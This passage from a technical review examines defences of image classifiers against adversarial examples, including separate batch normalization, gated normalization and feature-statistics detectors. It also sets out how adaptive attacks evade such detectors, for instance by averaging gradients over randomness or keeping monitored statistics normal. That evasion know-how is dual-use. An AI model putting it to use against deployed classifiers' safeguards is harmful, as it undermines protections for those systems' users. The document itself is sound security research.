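The other approach leaves the channels in place and changes how the network normalizes them. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network with two sets of batch normalization layers and one shared set of filters. Clean images pass through one set and attacked images through the other, so each set accumulates its own running statistics and learns its own scale and shift. According to *Fast AdvProp* (2022), each training step of this method attacks a batch of images using the layers for attacked images, then trains on the clean and attacked versions,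 each through its own layers.

Xie and colleagues designed their method, AdvProp, to improve accuracy on ordinary and unusual pictures, not as a defence. For a large ImageNet classifier, they gained 0.7 points on the standard test and 6.5 on corrupted images. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out that the network drops the layers for attacked images at test time, so it doesn't have to choose which layers to use.

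Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille used the same design for robustness in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255 and tested it with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any error. Training on attacked images alone gave 39.2% accuracy under attack. Adding clean images reduced this to 20.9%, but using separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images brought it back to 38.3%. On clean images, the network with separate layers reached 79.3% accuracy using its clean-image layers and 64.4% using its attacked-image layers.

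A network like this offers either high clean accuracy or robustness, depending on which layers it uses, so someone has to choose the layers for each image. Wang and colleagues note in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* that there is no sure way to know whether a test image is clean. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong choice, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. The layers for attacked images gave 82.8% accuracy on clean images and 46.2% under AutoAttack, while the layers for clean images gave 94.9% and 0.1%. Using the wrong layers therefore lowers accuracy by about 12 points on clean images and 46 points on attacked ones.

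On these figures, always using the clean layers would give more correct labels overall as long as fewer than about 21% of inputs were attacked, but it would leave a service with no protection against those attacks. The safe choice is to always use the layers for attacked images. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) classifies every test image this way. It uses separate layers only in training, to keep clean images from affecting the main network's statistics.

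### Predicting which statistics to use

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, let the network choose. Their layer has four branches, one for clean images and one each for attacks with an $L_1$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ budget, where $L_1$ is the sum of all absolute changes to the pixel values. In every such layer, a small network called a gate estimates the probability $g_k$ that the input belongs to branch $k$. The layer normalizes the input with the running statistics of each branch and blends the results:

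$$\hat z=\sum_{k=0}^{3}g_k\,\hat z^{(k)}$$

During training, each image goes through the branch for its true type, and the gates learn to predict that type. Blending the branches gave almost the same accuracy as using only the most likely one.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 with these layers correctly classified 48.7% of images under every attack tried, compared with 37.9% for the best earlier method. Its accuracy under AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 was 50.9%, although it had to handle three kinds of attack. A network adversarially trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks scored 42.3%. The extra branches may explain the difference, or the attacks may not have worked properly on the gated network.

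Some of the AutoAttack figures cannot be right unless the test images differ. A comparison network with two branches had 14.5% accuracy under Square Attack alone but 40.8% under the full AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack. On the same images, accuracy under a set of attacks can't be higher than accuracy under any one of them.

The gates correctly classified the type of 80% to 89% of inputs in the first layer but only 63% to 69% in the last. Liu and colleagues don't report which types were confused. Mistaking one kind of attack for another may do little harm, but mistaking an attacked image for a clean one could do as much harm as in the two-branch network. Accuracy on clean images was also lower with the gates, at 80.7%, than after ordinary training, at 89.7%.

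It is also doubtful that the gates work by reading channel means and variances. In a VGG-16 and a WideResNet-28, the four branches had almost identical running statistics in the first layer, which is where the ResNet-20's gates were most accurate. The first gate is a small convolutional network, so it could detect fine patterns that don't change a channel's mean or variance.

Liu and colleagues attacked the gates by further changing adversarial examples until the gates misclassified their type. Accuracy was 71% to 73%, higher than the 59% to 70% under ordinary PGD. The second step seems to have undone part of the first, because it no longer optimized for a wrong label. In another test, they computed attacks through one branch at a time, and accuracy hardly changed. Clean accuracy in that test was the same for all four branches, which suggests that they then classified the images with the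 full gated network. If so, they computed the attacks on single branches and only replayed them on the full network. A convincing test would optimize each attack for a wrong label and a wrong gate decision at the same time.

Adaptive feature alignment, a method from 2021, treats attack strength as a continuous quantity. It starts from the observation that feature statistics change smoothly and in one direction as an attack gets stronger, much as the spread narrowed with every further step of PGD in the network that Wang and colleagues measured. Features at intermediate strengths should then lie between those at the two extremes. The network has one normalization branch for the weakest attacks and another for the strongest, and a small network predicts a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for each input:

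$$\hat z=(1-w)\,\hat z_{\text{weak}}+w\,\hat z_{\text{strong}}$$

Suppose the first branch stores a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second stores a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. A value of 3 becomes 1.0 in the first branch and 0.4 in the second. For an input of medium attack strength, with $w=0.5$, the blend gives 0.7. A small error in $w$ changes the features only slightly, whereas a hard choice between branches would switch the value between 1.0 and 0.4. However, an attacker who can push $w$ towards 0 still moves the input towards the branch with the least protection. The blend also assumes that only attack strength matters, but two attacks with the same budget can shift the channels differently.

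### Two domains or two tasks

Xie and Yuille argue that separate normalization layers help because clean and attacked images come from two domains with different statistics. If one layer has to normalize both, its mean and variance fit neither. As evidence, they compare the running statistics of their two sets of layers in 20 randomly chosen channels. The statistics differed clearly, and the means and variances were larger for attacked images.

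They also replaced batch normalization with group normalization, which normalizes each image separately, so clean and attacked images no longer shared statistics but still shared one scale and shift. Trained on both kinds of image, this network had 39.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack and 67.5% on clean images. This is good evidence that mixed batch statistics caused the loss of robustness on ImageNet.

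Two sets of batch normalization layers differ in their statistics and in their learned scale and shift. Zhang and colleagues separated one of these at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when images pass through the layers, or the separated part of them, used for attacked images. The attack is AutoAttack.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
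|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.1 | 7.0 | 93.7 | 0.5 |
| Separate | Separate | 82.8 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 |
| Shared | Separate | 81.9 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 23.4 |
| Separate | Shared | 85.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 | 10.6 |

At the smaller budget, separating either the statistics or the scales and shifts brings most of the benefit. At the larger budget, separate scales and shifts bring all of it, while separate statistics bring less than half. The two-domain explanation suggests the opposite, because stronger attacks should move the statistics further apart.

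The accuracy of the shared network in the first row also depends heavily on the attack. At 8/255, it was 49.8% under ten steps of PGD and 7.0% under AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille reported that ordinary batch normalization can handle mixed training on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, but they tested with PGD, so this exception may not hold under a stronger attack.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues exchanged the parts after training. They kept the scale and shift for attacked images and recomputed the statistics by passing clean images through the network. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 46.6%, about the same as the original 46.2%. When they instead used the stored statistics from the clean layers, accuracy fell to 9.2%. Both sets of statistics came from clean images, but the second came from a network with a different scale and shift in every layer. The statistics have to match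 the network's own parameters, and it hardly matters whether they come from clean or attacked images. With the clean scale and shift, accuracy was practically zero whichever statistics they used.

This also explains the plots by Xie and Yuille, in which the two sets of statistics came from layers with different scales and shifts. It fits the earlier finding that training on attacked images with clean statistics did no harm.

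Zhang and colleagues propose that high clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks that need partly different parameters. To test this, they shared all the normalization layers and gave the network two final layers. At a budget of 16/255, the final layer for attacked images had 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.5% for a fully shared network. In another test, they shared every layer and penalized the network for giving different outputs to the clean and attacked versions of an image. That network reached 23.6% under attack and 68.9% on clean images, both better than the attacked branch of the network with separate layers. Robustness in this setting therefore doesn't require separate statistics, scales or shifts.

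Other groups have found much the same. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports high clean and robust accuracy with shared batch statistics, as long as clean and attacked images each have their own scale and shift. Using a separate scale and shift also worked with layer normalization, which has no batch statistics to separate. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) used separate normalization layers for simply and heavily altered training images. Separating either the statistics or the scale and shift worked, but separating both worked best.

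The group normalization result is harder to explain with the two-task account, because that network was robust with a single scale and shift and no added penalty. Mixed statistics may do more harm on ImageNet, or per-image normalization may make it easier for one set of parameters to serve both tasks. Repeating the experiment of Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet, with the same network and attack as Xie and Yuille, would help decide between these explanations. For a defender, the result of exchanging statistics after training matters more. If clean and attacked images give interchangeable statistics, a gate that picks the right mean and variance for each image would help little through that choice, and any benefit would have to come from the scale and shift that go with them.

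## The assumptions of Gaussian statistics and large batches

Several of these methods assume that channel statistics follow a Gaussian distribution, and several need a large batch to estimate those statistics. Both assumptions often fail for real classifiers. A filter that responds mainly to dogs can produce two peaks instead of one, and many services receive images one at a time. The permutation tests don't depend on the shape of the distribution. FSU, which adds noise to channel statistics, has no effect on a single image.

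| Method | Assumed shape | Images needed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| FSU | Gaussian per-image means and standard deviations | A batch |
| James-Stein normalization | Gaussian values within each channel | A batch, unless it uses running statistics |
| Mahalanobis detector | Gaussian channel means within each class, with the same covariance for all classes | One |
| Permutation tests such as USAD | None | Usually tens |
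| Normalizing with the test batch | None, but it corrects only the mean and variance | About eight or more |

### Why a large batch doesn't make the statistics Gaussian

Wang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that per-image means and standard deviations are approximately Gaussian when the batch is large enough. But a larger batch gives a better estimate of their distribution without changing the distribution's shape.

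Suppose a channel has a mean of 1 for pictures of dogs and 0.1 for all other pictures, and one picture in ten shows a dog. Across all pictures, the channel's mean has an average of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.27. A Gaussian distribution with the same average and standard deviation would put 24% of the means below zero and only 0.1% above 1. However, the actual distribution has two peaks, with about 90% of the means at 0.1 and about 10% at 1, whether the batch has 1,000 images or a million.

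The assumption may come from a misreading of the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent values is approximately Gaussian. The theorem applies to the *pooled* mean, which averages over all images in the batch. The pooled means of many 1,000-image batches would therefore be approximately Gaussian, even if the 1,000 per-image means within each batch were not.

Each per-image mean is an average over positions, which could bring its distribution closer to a Gaussian. How close it gets depends on the number of positions and on the distribution of the values being averaged. Many layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their outputs have a long tail on one side only. Skewness measures this asymmetry and is zero for a Gaussian. If the values before the ReLU are Gaussian with mean zero, the skewness after it is 1.64. Averaging $n$ independent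 values divides the skewness by $\sqrt n$, which leaves 0.05 for a 32-by-32 grid but 0.41 for a 4-by-4 grid.

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues place FSU after the fourth block of a ResNet-18 during attacks and predictions. Each channel there has only 4×4 = 16 positions. Neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so they are not independent. If the 16 positions carry as much information as four independent ones, the skewness is 0.82.

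More positions wouldn't remove the differences between images either. In the dog example, a finer grid would measure each picture's mean more precisely, making the two peaks narrower and easier to tell apart.

Many channels do seem to depend on the class. Bai and colleagues studied the 512 channels just before the final layer of a ResNet-18 and found many that clean images of a given class rarely activated. The density plots by Wang and colleagues can't settle the question because they show averages over 512 channels, which can look like a bell curve even if no single channel does.

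A further problem is that standard deviations cannot be negative, so a Gaussian approximates their distribution well only if their mean is several times larger than their spread. A filter in a late layer may respond to nothing in most images, and its standard deviation is zero for each of those images.

### What happens when the shape is wrong

FSU depends less on the Gaussian assumption than its description suggests. The proof that FSU increases the variance of the statistics requires only that the noise is independent of them and has a finite variance. The Gaussian shape matters more for the statistics that individual images receive. In the dog example, FSU would give a picture without a dog a negative mean in 36% of draws, although a clean image's mean can't be negative after a ReLU.

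The noise can also reverse a channel's pattern. If the new standard deviation is negative, the positions with the strongest responses get the lowest values. This is extremely rare when an image has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the spread across the batch is 0.02, but with the same spread and an image standard deviation of only 0.02, it happens 16% of the time.

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of noise for DSU, the training method that FSU is based on. The table shows percentage accuracy on unfamiliar picture styles (PACS) and percentage overlap with the correct regions in street scenes.

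| Noise during training | Picture styles | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 37.0 |
| Gaussian, scaled to each channel's spread | 84.1 | 43.1 |
| Uniform, within one spread of the original value | 81.9 | 41.6 |
| Gaussian, scaled to the average spread of all channels | 80.2 | 39.3 |
| Gaussian, fixed standard deviation of 1 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| Gaussian, fixed standard deviation of 0.1 | 81.2 | 39.8 |
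| Gaussian, fixed standard deviation of 0.01 | 79.3 | 40.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian's unlimited range helps produce more varied features, but the uniform noise was also weaker. Its standard deviation is only 58% of the channel's spread, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise's shape from that of its strength. Using the right noise size for each channel made a larger difference, 3.9 points on PACS compared with 2.2 for switching from uniform to Gaussian noise. These results concern new styles, and the best noise against attacks could be different.

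James-Stein normalization makes the stronger assumption that the individual values in a channel are Gaussian. Ivolgina and colleagues use this assumption to derive the distribution of the estimated variance. The theory they cite concerns very wide networks with random weights, so it may not describe a trained network. The derivation also treats all values as independent, although neighbouring positions are correlated. If 32,768 values carry as much information as 3,277 independent ones, the upper limit on the correction to a typical channel's variance rises from about 0.01% to 0.12%. Even then, the correction is too small to do much harm if the assumption is violated.

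The shape of the feature distribution affects which images the Mahalanobis detector flags as unusual. Suppose a channel's mean is about 1 for cats photographed indoors and about 5 for cats photographed outdoors, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The class average is 3 and the variance is 4.25. A typical cat image has a squared distance of about 0.94, while an image with a channel mean of 3, which resembles neither group, has a distance of zero. The detector would rate this image as more normal than almost any real cat image. A defender can still get the intended false-alarm rate by setting the threshold on clean images, but attacks that move features into the gap between the groups would be harder to detect.

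Permutation tests keep their false-alarm rate whatever the shape, although a skewed or two-peaked distribution can make an attack easier or harder to detect.

### Estimation error and batch size

Even if the per-image means are Gaussian, a small batch gives a poor estimate of their spread. The typical relative error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(B-1)}}$$

for $B$ independent images. The table also shows how often a batch would contain no dogs if one picture in ten shows a dog.

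| Images in the batch | Error of the estimated spread | Chance of no dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | 43% |
| 16 | 18% | 19% |
| 32 | 13% | 3% |
| 128 | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 2% | Practically zero |

The Gaussian formula underestimates the error for the dog channel. With 128 images, the typical error in the estimated spread is about 12%, rather than the 6% the formula gives, because the estimate depends on how many dogs happen to be in the batch. With eight images, the estimated spread is zero in 43% of batches, and FSU then leaves the channel's mean unchanged.

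Moderate errors may not matter much during training, when the network sees thousands of batches and the errors partly average out. Li and colleagues trained DSU with five batch sizes from 16 to 256, and it improved accuracy on PACS by 3.9 to 5.1 percentage points. The gain was smallest with 16 images, but it did not rise steadily with batch size and was only 4.3 points with 128.

At test time, one poor estimate of the batch statistics can determine the label. Wang and colleagues trained FSU with batches of 128 images but tested it with batches of 1,000, for which the estimation error is negligible. Their results therefore apply to a service that can collect very large batches of images before classifying them.

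### A single image

In a batch of one image, FSU adds no noise, because the spread across the batch is zero. Any remaining robustness would have to come from training with FSU, which seems to provide little. In a test on MNIST under FGSM, Wang and colleagues found that a network that used FSU only during training was about as accurate as an ordinary network, which had 13.6% accuracy. Accuracy was 90.6% when the network also used FSU during the attack and the prediction.

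A defender could measure each channel's spread on the training images and store it, as batch normalization does with its running statistics. The amount of noise FSU adds to each image would then no longer depend on the size of the batch or on which other images are in it.

*Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* (2023) uses stored values of this kind in DSU++, an extension of DSU that corrects single images at test time. It stores the average $m$ and the spread $S$ of the per-image means from training. If the mean $\mu$ of a test image is more than $n$ spreads from $m$, DSU++ moves it part of the way back:

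$$\mu'=\mu+\omega\,\mathrm{sign}(m-\mu)\,\max\big(|m-\mu|-nS,\;0\big)$$

DSU++ corrects the standard deviation in the same way. The best settings were $n=1$ and $\omega=0.5$, which halve the part of the deviation that exceeds one spread. For a channel with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.224, the normal range ends at 0.724. An image with a mean of 0.9 exceeds that limit by 0.176, so DSU++ lowers the mean to 0.812.

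On PACS, this correction raised accuracy from 79.0% to 82.3% without the random noise in training, and from 84.1% to 85.2% with it. The correction added about 1% to the time per image. The experiments covered changes of style and scene, and an attack could be harder to correct. In this example, an attack that raises a channel's mean from 0.3 to 0.45 stays inside the normal range, so DSU++ would not correct it.

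The correction can also remove useful information when the statistics have several peaks. In the dog channel, the normal range ends at 0.46, so DSU++ would lower the mean of every clean dog picture from 1 to 0.73. *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* reports a similar trade-off, in which correcting too many images or correcting them too strongly lowered accuracy.

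### Normalizing with a small test batch

If a batch normalization layer uses the statistics of the current batch and that batch contains one image, the layer subtracts the image's own mean, so all images end up with the same mean in each channel. This removes information that the network learned to use. Awais and colleagues normalized with the statistics of test batches of 128 images and found that performance fell to zero when the batches were small.

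A network can learn to classify images without the per-image means. A ResNet-50 that Benz, Zhang and Kweon trained with instance normalization reached 68.0% on clean ImageNet images. Losing the means is a problem for a network trained with larger batches, because its weights were fitted to activations that included the differences between images.

RobustNorm tolerates small batches better, especially with a stored mean. A likely reason is that it divides by a small power of the range. For independent Gaussian values, the expected range is about 4.7 standard deviations for 64 values and 7.6 for 8,192. Raising both to the power of 0.2 gives divisors that differ by only 10%.

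The number of images matters more than the number of positions. In the three-image example from the first section, the per-image means have a variance of 0.67 and the values within each image have a variance of 1. With 8-by-8 grids and $B$ independent images, the variance of the estimated pooled mean is

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(0.67+\frac{1}{64}\Big)$$

so the typical error is 0.83 for one image, 0.29 for eight and 0.07 for 128. A finer grid would reduce only the second term, which is already small. If an attack shifts the channel by 0.5, subtracting the mean of a single image introduces a larger error than the one it removes.

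*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) measured how batch size affects a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet pictures with corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. The error is scaled so that AlexNet, an older network, scores 100%. With running statistics, the ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. With the statistics of the test batch alone, it did better than this once batches had about eight images, and its error levelled off near 62.2% at batches of 16 to 32.

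Schneider and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of statistics:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{run}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, and $N$ is the number of images the running statistics count as. The variances were mixed in the same way. With $N=16$, one test image lowered the error to 71.4%, although it contributed only 1/17 of the mean. With eight images and a value of $N$ chosen on other corruptions, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6%, close to the 50.7% reached with all 50,000 images.

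Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result without mixing in the running statistics. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, they estimated new statistics from 32 images and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%. Mixing therefore seems to reduce the number of images needed from about 32 to eight.

The benefit of new statistics depends on the network. Schneider and colleagues found almost no change for a ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, whose error went from 51.7% to 51.6%. For a larger version, new statistics raised the error from 45.7% to 47.3%. Training on such varied images may make the stored statistics suitable for a wider range of inputs.

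These experiments show how many images the estimates need, but not that a batch of that size would protect against an attack. Every image in a test batch had the same type and strength of corruption, so a shared correction could fit them all. Attacks may shift each image differently. When researchers ran AutoAttack on the defended network, batch statistics gained at most 3 points.

### Batches with few classes

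A large batch can still give misleading statistics if most of its images show the same thing. Suppose the dog channel's values within each image have a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows the average normalized value for dog images and for other images as the share of dog images in the batch grows.

| Share of dogs | Pooled mean | Pooled standard deviation | Dogs after normalization | Other pictures after normalization |
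|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 | – | 0 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.40 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | – |

The channel clearly separates dogs from other animals in a mixed batch, but in a batch of only dogs its average is zero, the same as for cats in a batch without dogs. More pictures of dogs would make the estimates more precise, but the average would still be zero.

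The label of an image can therefore depend on the other images in its batch. If the next layer needs a value above 1 to recognize a dog, it will recognize the same picture in the 10% batch but not in the 50% batch. This could easily happen, for instance when a user uploads a holiday album or a camera sends successive frames of the same scene. This dependence also makes errors hard to reproduce, because an operator investigating a wrong label needs the whole batch.

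Test results also depend on the order of the images. Shuffling the images gives each batch a mix of classes, which suits this defence. The same network could do much worse if the images were sorted by class.

Mixing in running statistics reduces the problem. If the running statistics come from data with 10% dogs and have the same weight as the statistics of an all-dog batch, the normalized value for dogs is about 1.1 instead of 0. But the mixture cancels less of the shift an attack causes, so the defender has to choose between stable labels and a stronger correction.

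### Models without batch normalization

Networks without batch normalization have no running statistics to become outdated. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on corruptions, using either group normalization or Fixup, a way of setting initial weights that makes normalization unnecessary. Awais and colleagues tested similar alternatives in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.02. The table combines the two experiments.

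| Network | ImageNet corruption error | CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, running statistics | 76.7 | 23.8 |
| Group normalization | 72.4 | – |
| Layer normalization | – | 30.1 |
| Fixup | 72.0 | 39.0 |
| Batch normalization, test statistics | 62.2 | 46.6 |

In both experiments, the alternatives did better than batch normalization with running statistics but worse than batch normalization with test-batch statistics. Under the attack, test-batch statistics may have done better largely because the adversarial examples were made for the old normalization and then replayed. The advantage of layer normalization is also uncertain, since Benz, Zhang and Kweon found it slightly less robust than batch normalization under a different attack.

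Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, so a defender cannot simply switch them from running to batch statistics. Detection is easier to transfer because the Mahalanobis detector and the permutation tests need only a feature vector for each image. USAD has worked well on a vision transformer. A defender can also calculate average features from clean images once and store them for comparison, even if the network does not use them.

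FSU and DSU++ could work on transformers in principle. A transformer divides the image into patches and computes features for each one, so the mean and standard deviation of each feature over all patches can replace the channel statistics. With 16-by-16-pixel patches, a 224-by-224 image gives 196 positions in every layer, many more than the 16 in a late ResNet-18 layer on CIFAR-10. However, transformer layers exchange information between patches, so these positions are not independent either.

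## Attackers who know the defence or share the batch

Many of the defences described so far did much worse against attacks designed with them in mind. Such attacks take work to design, and a poorly designed one can make a defence look more robust than it is. If a defence pools statistics over a batch, an attacker can also leave the victim's image unchanged and alter other images in the batch.

### What a fair test contains

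*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes attackers by what they know. The weakest doesn't know that a defence exists, the next knows its design but not its exact parameters, and the strongest knows both. A defence should withstand the strongest attacker, but many published scores apply only to the weakest.

If a defence changes the features, the attacker has to compute gradients through the whole defended network, including any new statistics, channel weights or gates. If the network also contains random noise, one gradient reflects only one draw of that noise. A fair attack averages over $k$ draws $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

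$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 1, and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then has the wrong sign 37% of the time, so an attack like PGD often moves the pixel in the wrong direction. Averaging 10 draws lowers this to 15%, and averaging 100 lowers it to 0.04%.

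Against a detector, an attack must both cause a wrong label and keep the monitored statistic within its normal range. Carlini and Wagner do this by adding a penalty for being detected. A badly scaled penalty can make the attack fail even when adversarial examples that would evade the detector exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy could together leave as little as 20% if they succeed on different images. They also object to limits on the attacker's computing time. Making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust, so results from five-step attacks, such as most of those for USAD, are only a first check.

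### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Two of the ten rely on statistics covered in earlier sections, and both failed even against a CW attack not designed to evade them.

The first is Li and Li's cascade, which examines the statistics of convolutional filters. Carlini and Wagner trained it on CW examples. On MNIST, its first stage flagged 62% of adversarial images and 37% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 56% and 40%, not much better than guessing.

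They report even worse results for the full cascade, with false-alarm rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. However, the cascade they describe accepts an image only if every stage accepts it, whereas Li and Li's accepts it as soon as one stage does. False alarms accumulate from stage to stage under the stricter rule, so these two figures may not apply to the original design. The first-stage results don't depend on which rule is used.

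The other is the MMD test by Grosse and colleagues. It found no significant difference between clean and adversarial images with 100 MNIST images, or even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The test compares pixels, which the CW attack barely changes. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the average change had an $L_2$ norm of 0.169, which is typically about 0.8/255 per value if pixel values range from 0 to 1. The FGSM attack that Grosse and colleagues had detected easily changed values by up to 70/255. Carlini and Wagner doubted that statistical tests could work without major changes. Later tests made such a change by comparing hidden features instead of pixels.

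Hidden features alone are not enough, though. One of the ten detectors took an image's features just before the final layer and estimated how typical they were of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical than the originals.

The detector that held up best runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and flags images whose outputs vary. The first adaptive attack on it failed, with 60% of adversarial images still detected. Carlini and Wagner then rewrote the loss so that an image had to fool several random versions of the network at once, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but were still too small to see. Randomness can therefore make attacks harder, but the first one failed because its loss was poorly chosen, not because the detector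 was robust.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that give an attacker useless gradients without removing the adversarial examples. This can happen when a network contains sudden jumps, is random, or uses such a long chain of calculations that the gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

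Of the seven, stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some activations in each layer to zero, has the most in common with FSU. Its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, about 8/255. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the network ten times out of ten, which excludes successes that depend on one lucky draw. The same test would show how much of FSU's accuracy under PGD is real.

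Several signs suggest that gradients are misleading the attack:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with full access to the network.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

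Channel-wise activation suppressing showed an even clearer sign, with higher accuracy under one attack than on clean images. These signs mean that the attack needs improvement, but their absence doesn't prove that a defence works.

Adversarial training showed none of them. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 47% at 0.031, which matched the original results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but adds that it scales poorly with model size, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and lowers clean accuracy. The baseline is also higher now, since the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Most defences based on channel statistics have been tried only on smaller networks, so they also need to be compared with the same network without the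 defence.

Adding a defence to adversarial training can reduce robustness. One of the nine defences encodes each pixel value as a series of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a better attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

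### Adaptive tests that were too weak

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although the developers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. Often the developers had reused an attack designed for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defence.

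One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, detects attacks using the same idea as the noise test in USAD. It adds noise to an image and checks how much the class scores change. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because they produce extreme results. PGD makes the network unusually confident in the wrong label, while CW stops just past the decision boundary, where noise has a large effect.

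Tramèr and colleagues instead made adversarial images whose class scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The developers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The new attack lowered this rate to 17%, or to 10% for a version that uses ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the adversarial images. The developers had tried averaging too, but with the ordinary PGD objective, which still produced images that the classifier was overconfident about.

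This result weakens the suggestion by Zhou and colleagues that an adversarial example can't easily be stable under noise, because in a network with ordinary training it can be. Matching the scores of another class is much harder in an adversarially trained network, so a detector may work better when combined with such a network.

Another of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the gradient is valid only in a very small region. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over many nearby points and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 50.0% to 0.16%. Channel-wise activation suppressing also changes abruptly when it switches between sets of channel weights.

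Random defences also have a simpler weakness. One of the thirteen classifiers mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time when it classified them repeatedly, so an attacker could submit the same image until the classifier mislabelled it.

### The cost of keeping statistics normal

Keeping a few means and variances normal costs an attacker little because an image has so many values to adjust. For small changes, keeping one channel mean constant rules out only one direction of change among the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose a detector monitors $k$ statistics, and the directions that affect them are unrelated to the direction of the attack. With the same $L_2$ budget, the attacker keeps about

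$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k}{3072}}$$

of the original effect on the loss. For ten statistics this is 99.8%. For 1,024 statistics, the means and standard deviations of 512 channels, it is still 82%.

Late-layer statistics do affect the label. A standard ResNet computes its class scores from the means of its last channels, so the label can't change if all those means stay the same. But the detector doesn't have the original image for comparison, so it can only check whether the means look normal. An attacker who wants a cat labelled as a dog can aim for means typical of dog images.

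A batch test restricts an attacker more than a single-image test does, because batch averages vary less than the values for single images. In the earlier example, an attack raised a channel mean by 0.5, which is only 0.6 of the standard deviation between clean images (0.82). The average over 50 clean images has a standard error of 0.12, so if all 50 images shift by 0.5, their average moves by 4.3 standard errors.

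The attacker could raise the mean in half the images and lower it in the other half. This keeps the average the same but raises the standard deviation across the batch from 0.82 to 0.96, which a test of spread might detect. The more statistics a test combines, the more the attacker has to balance across all the images at once. This makes evasion harder but not impossible, as the longer adaptive attack on USAD showed.

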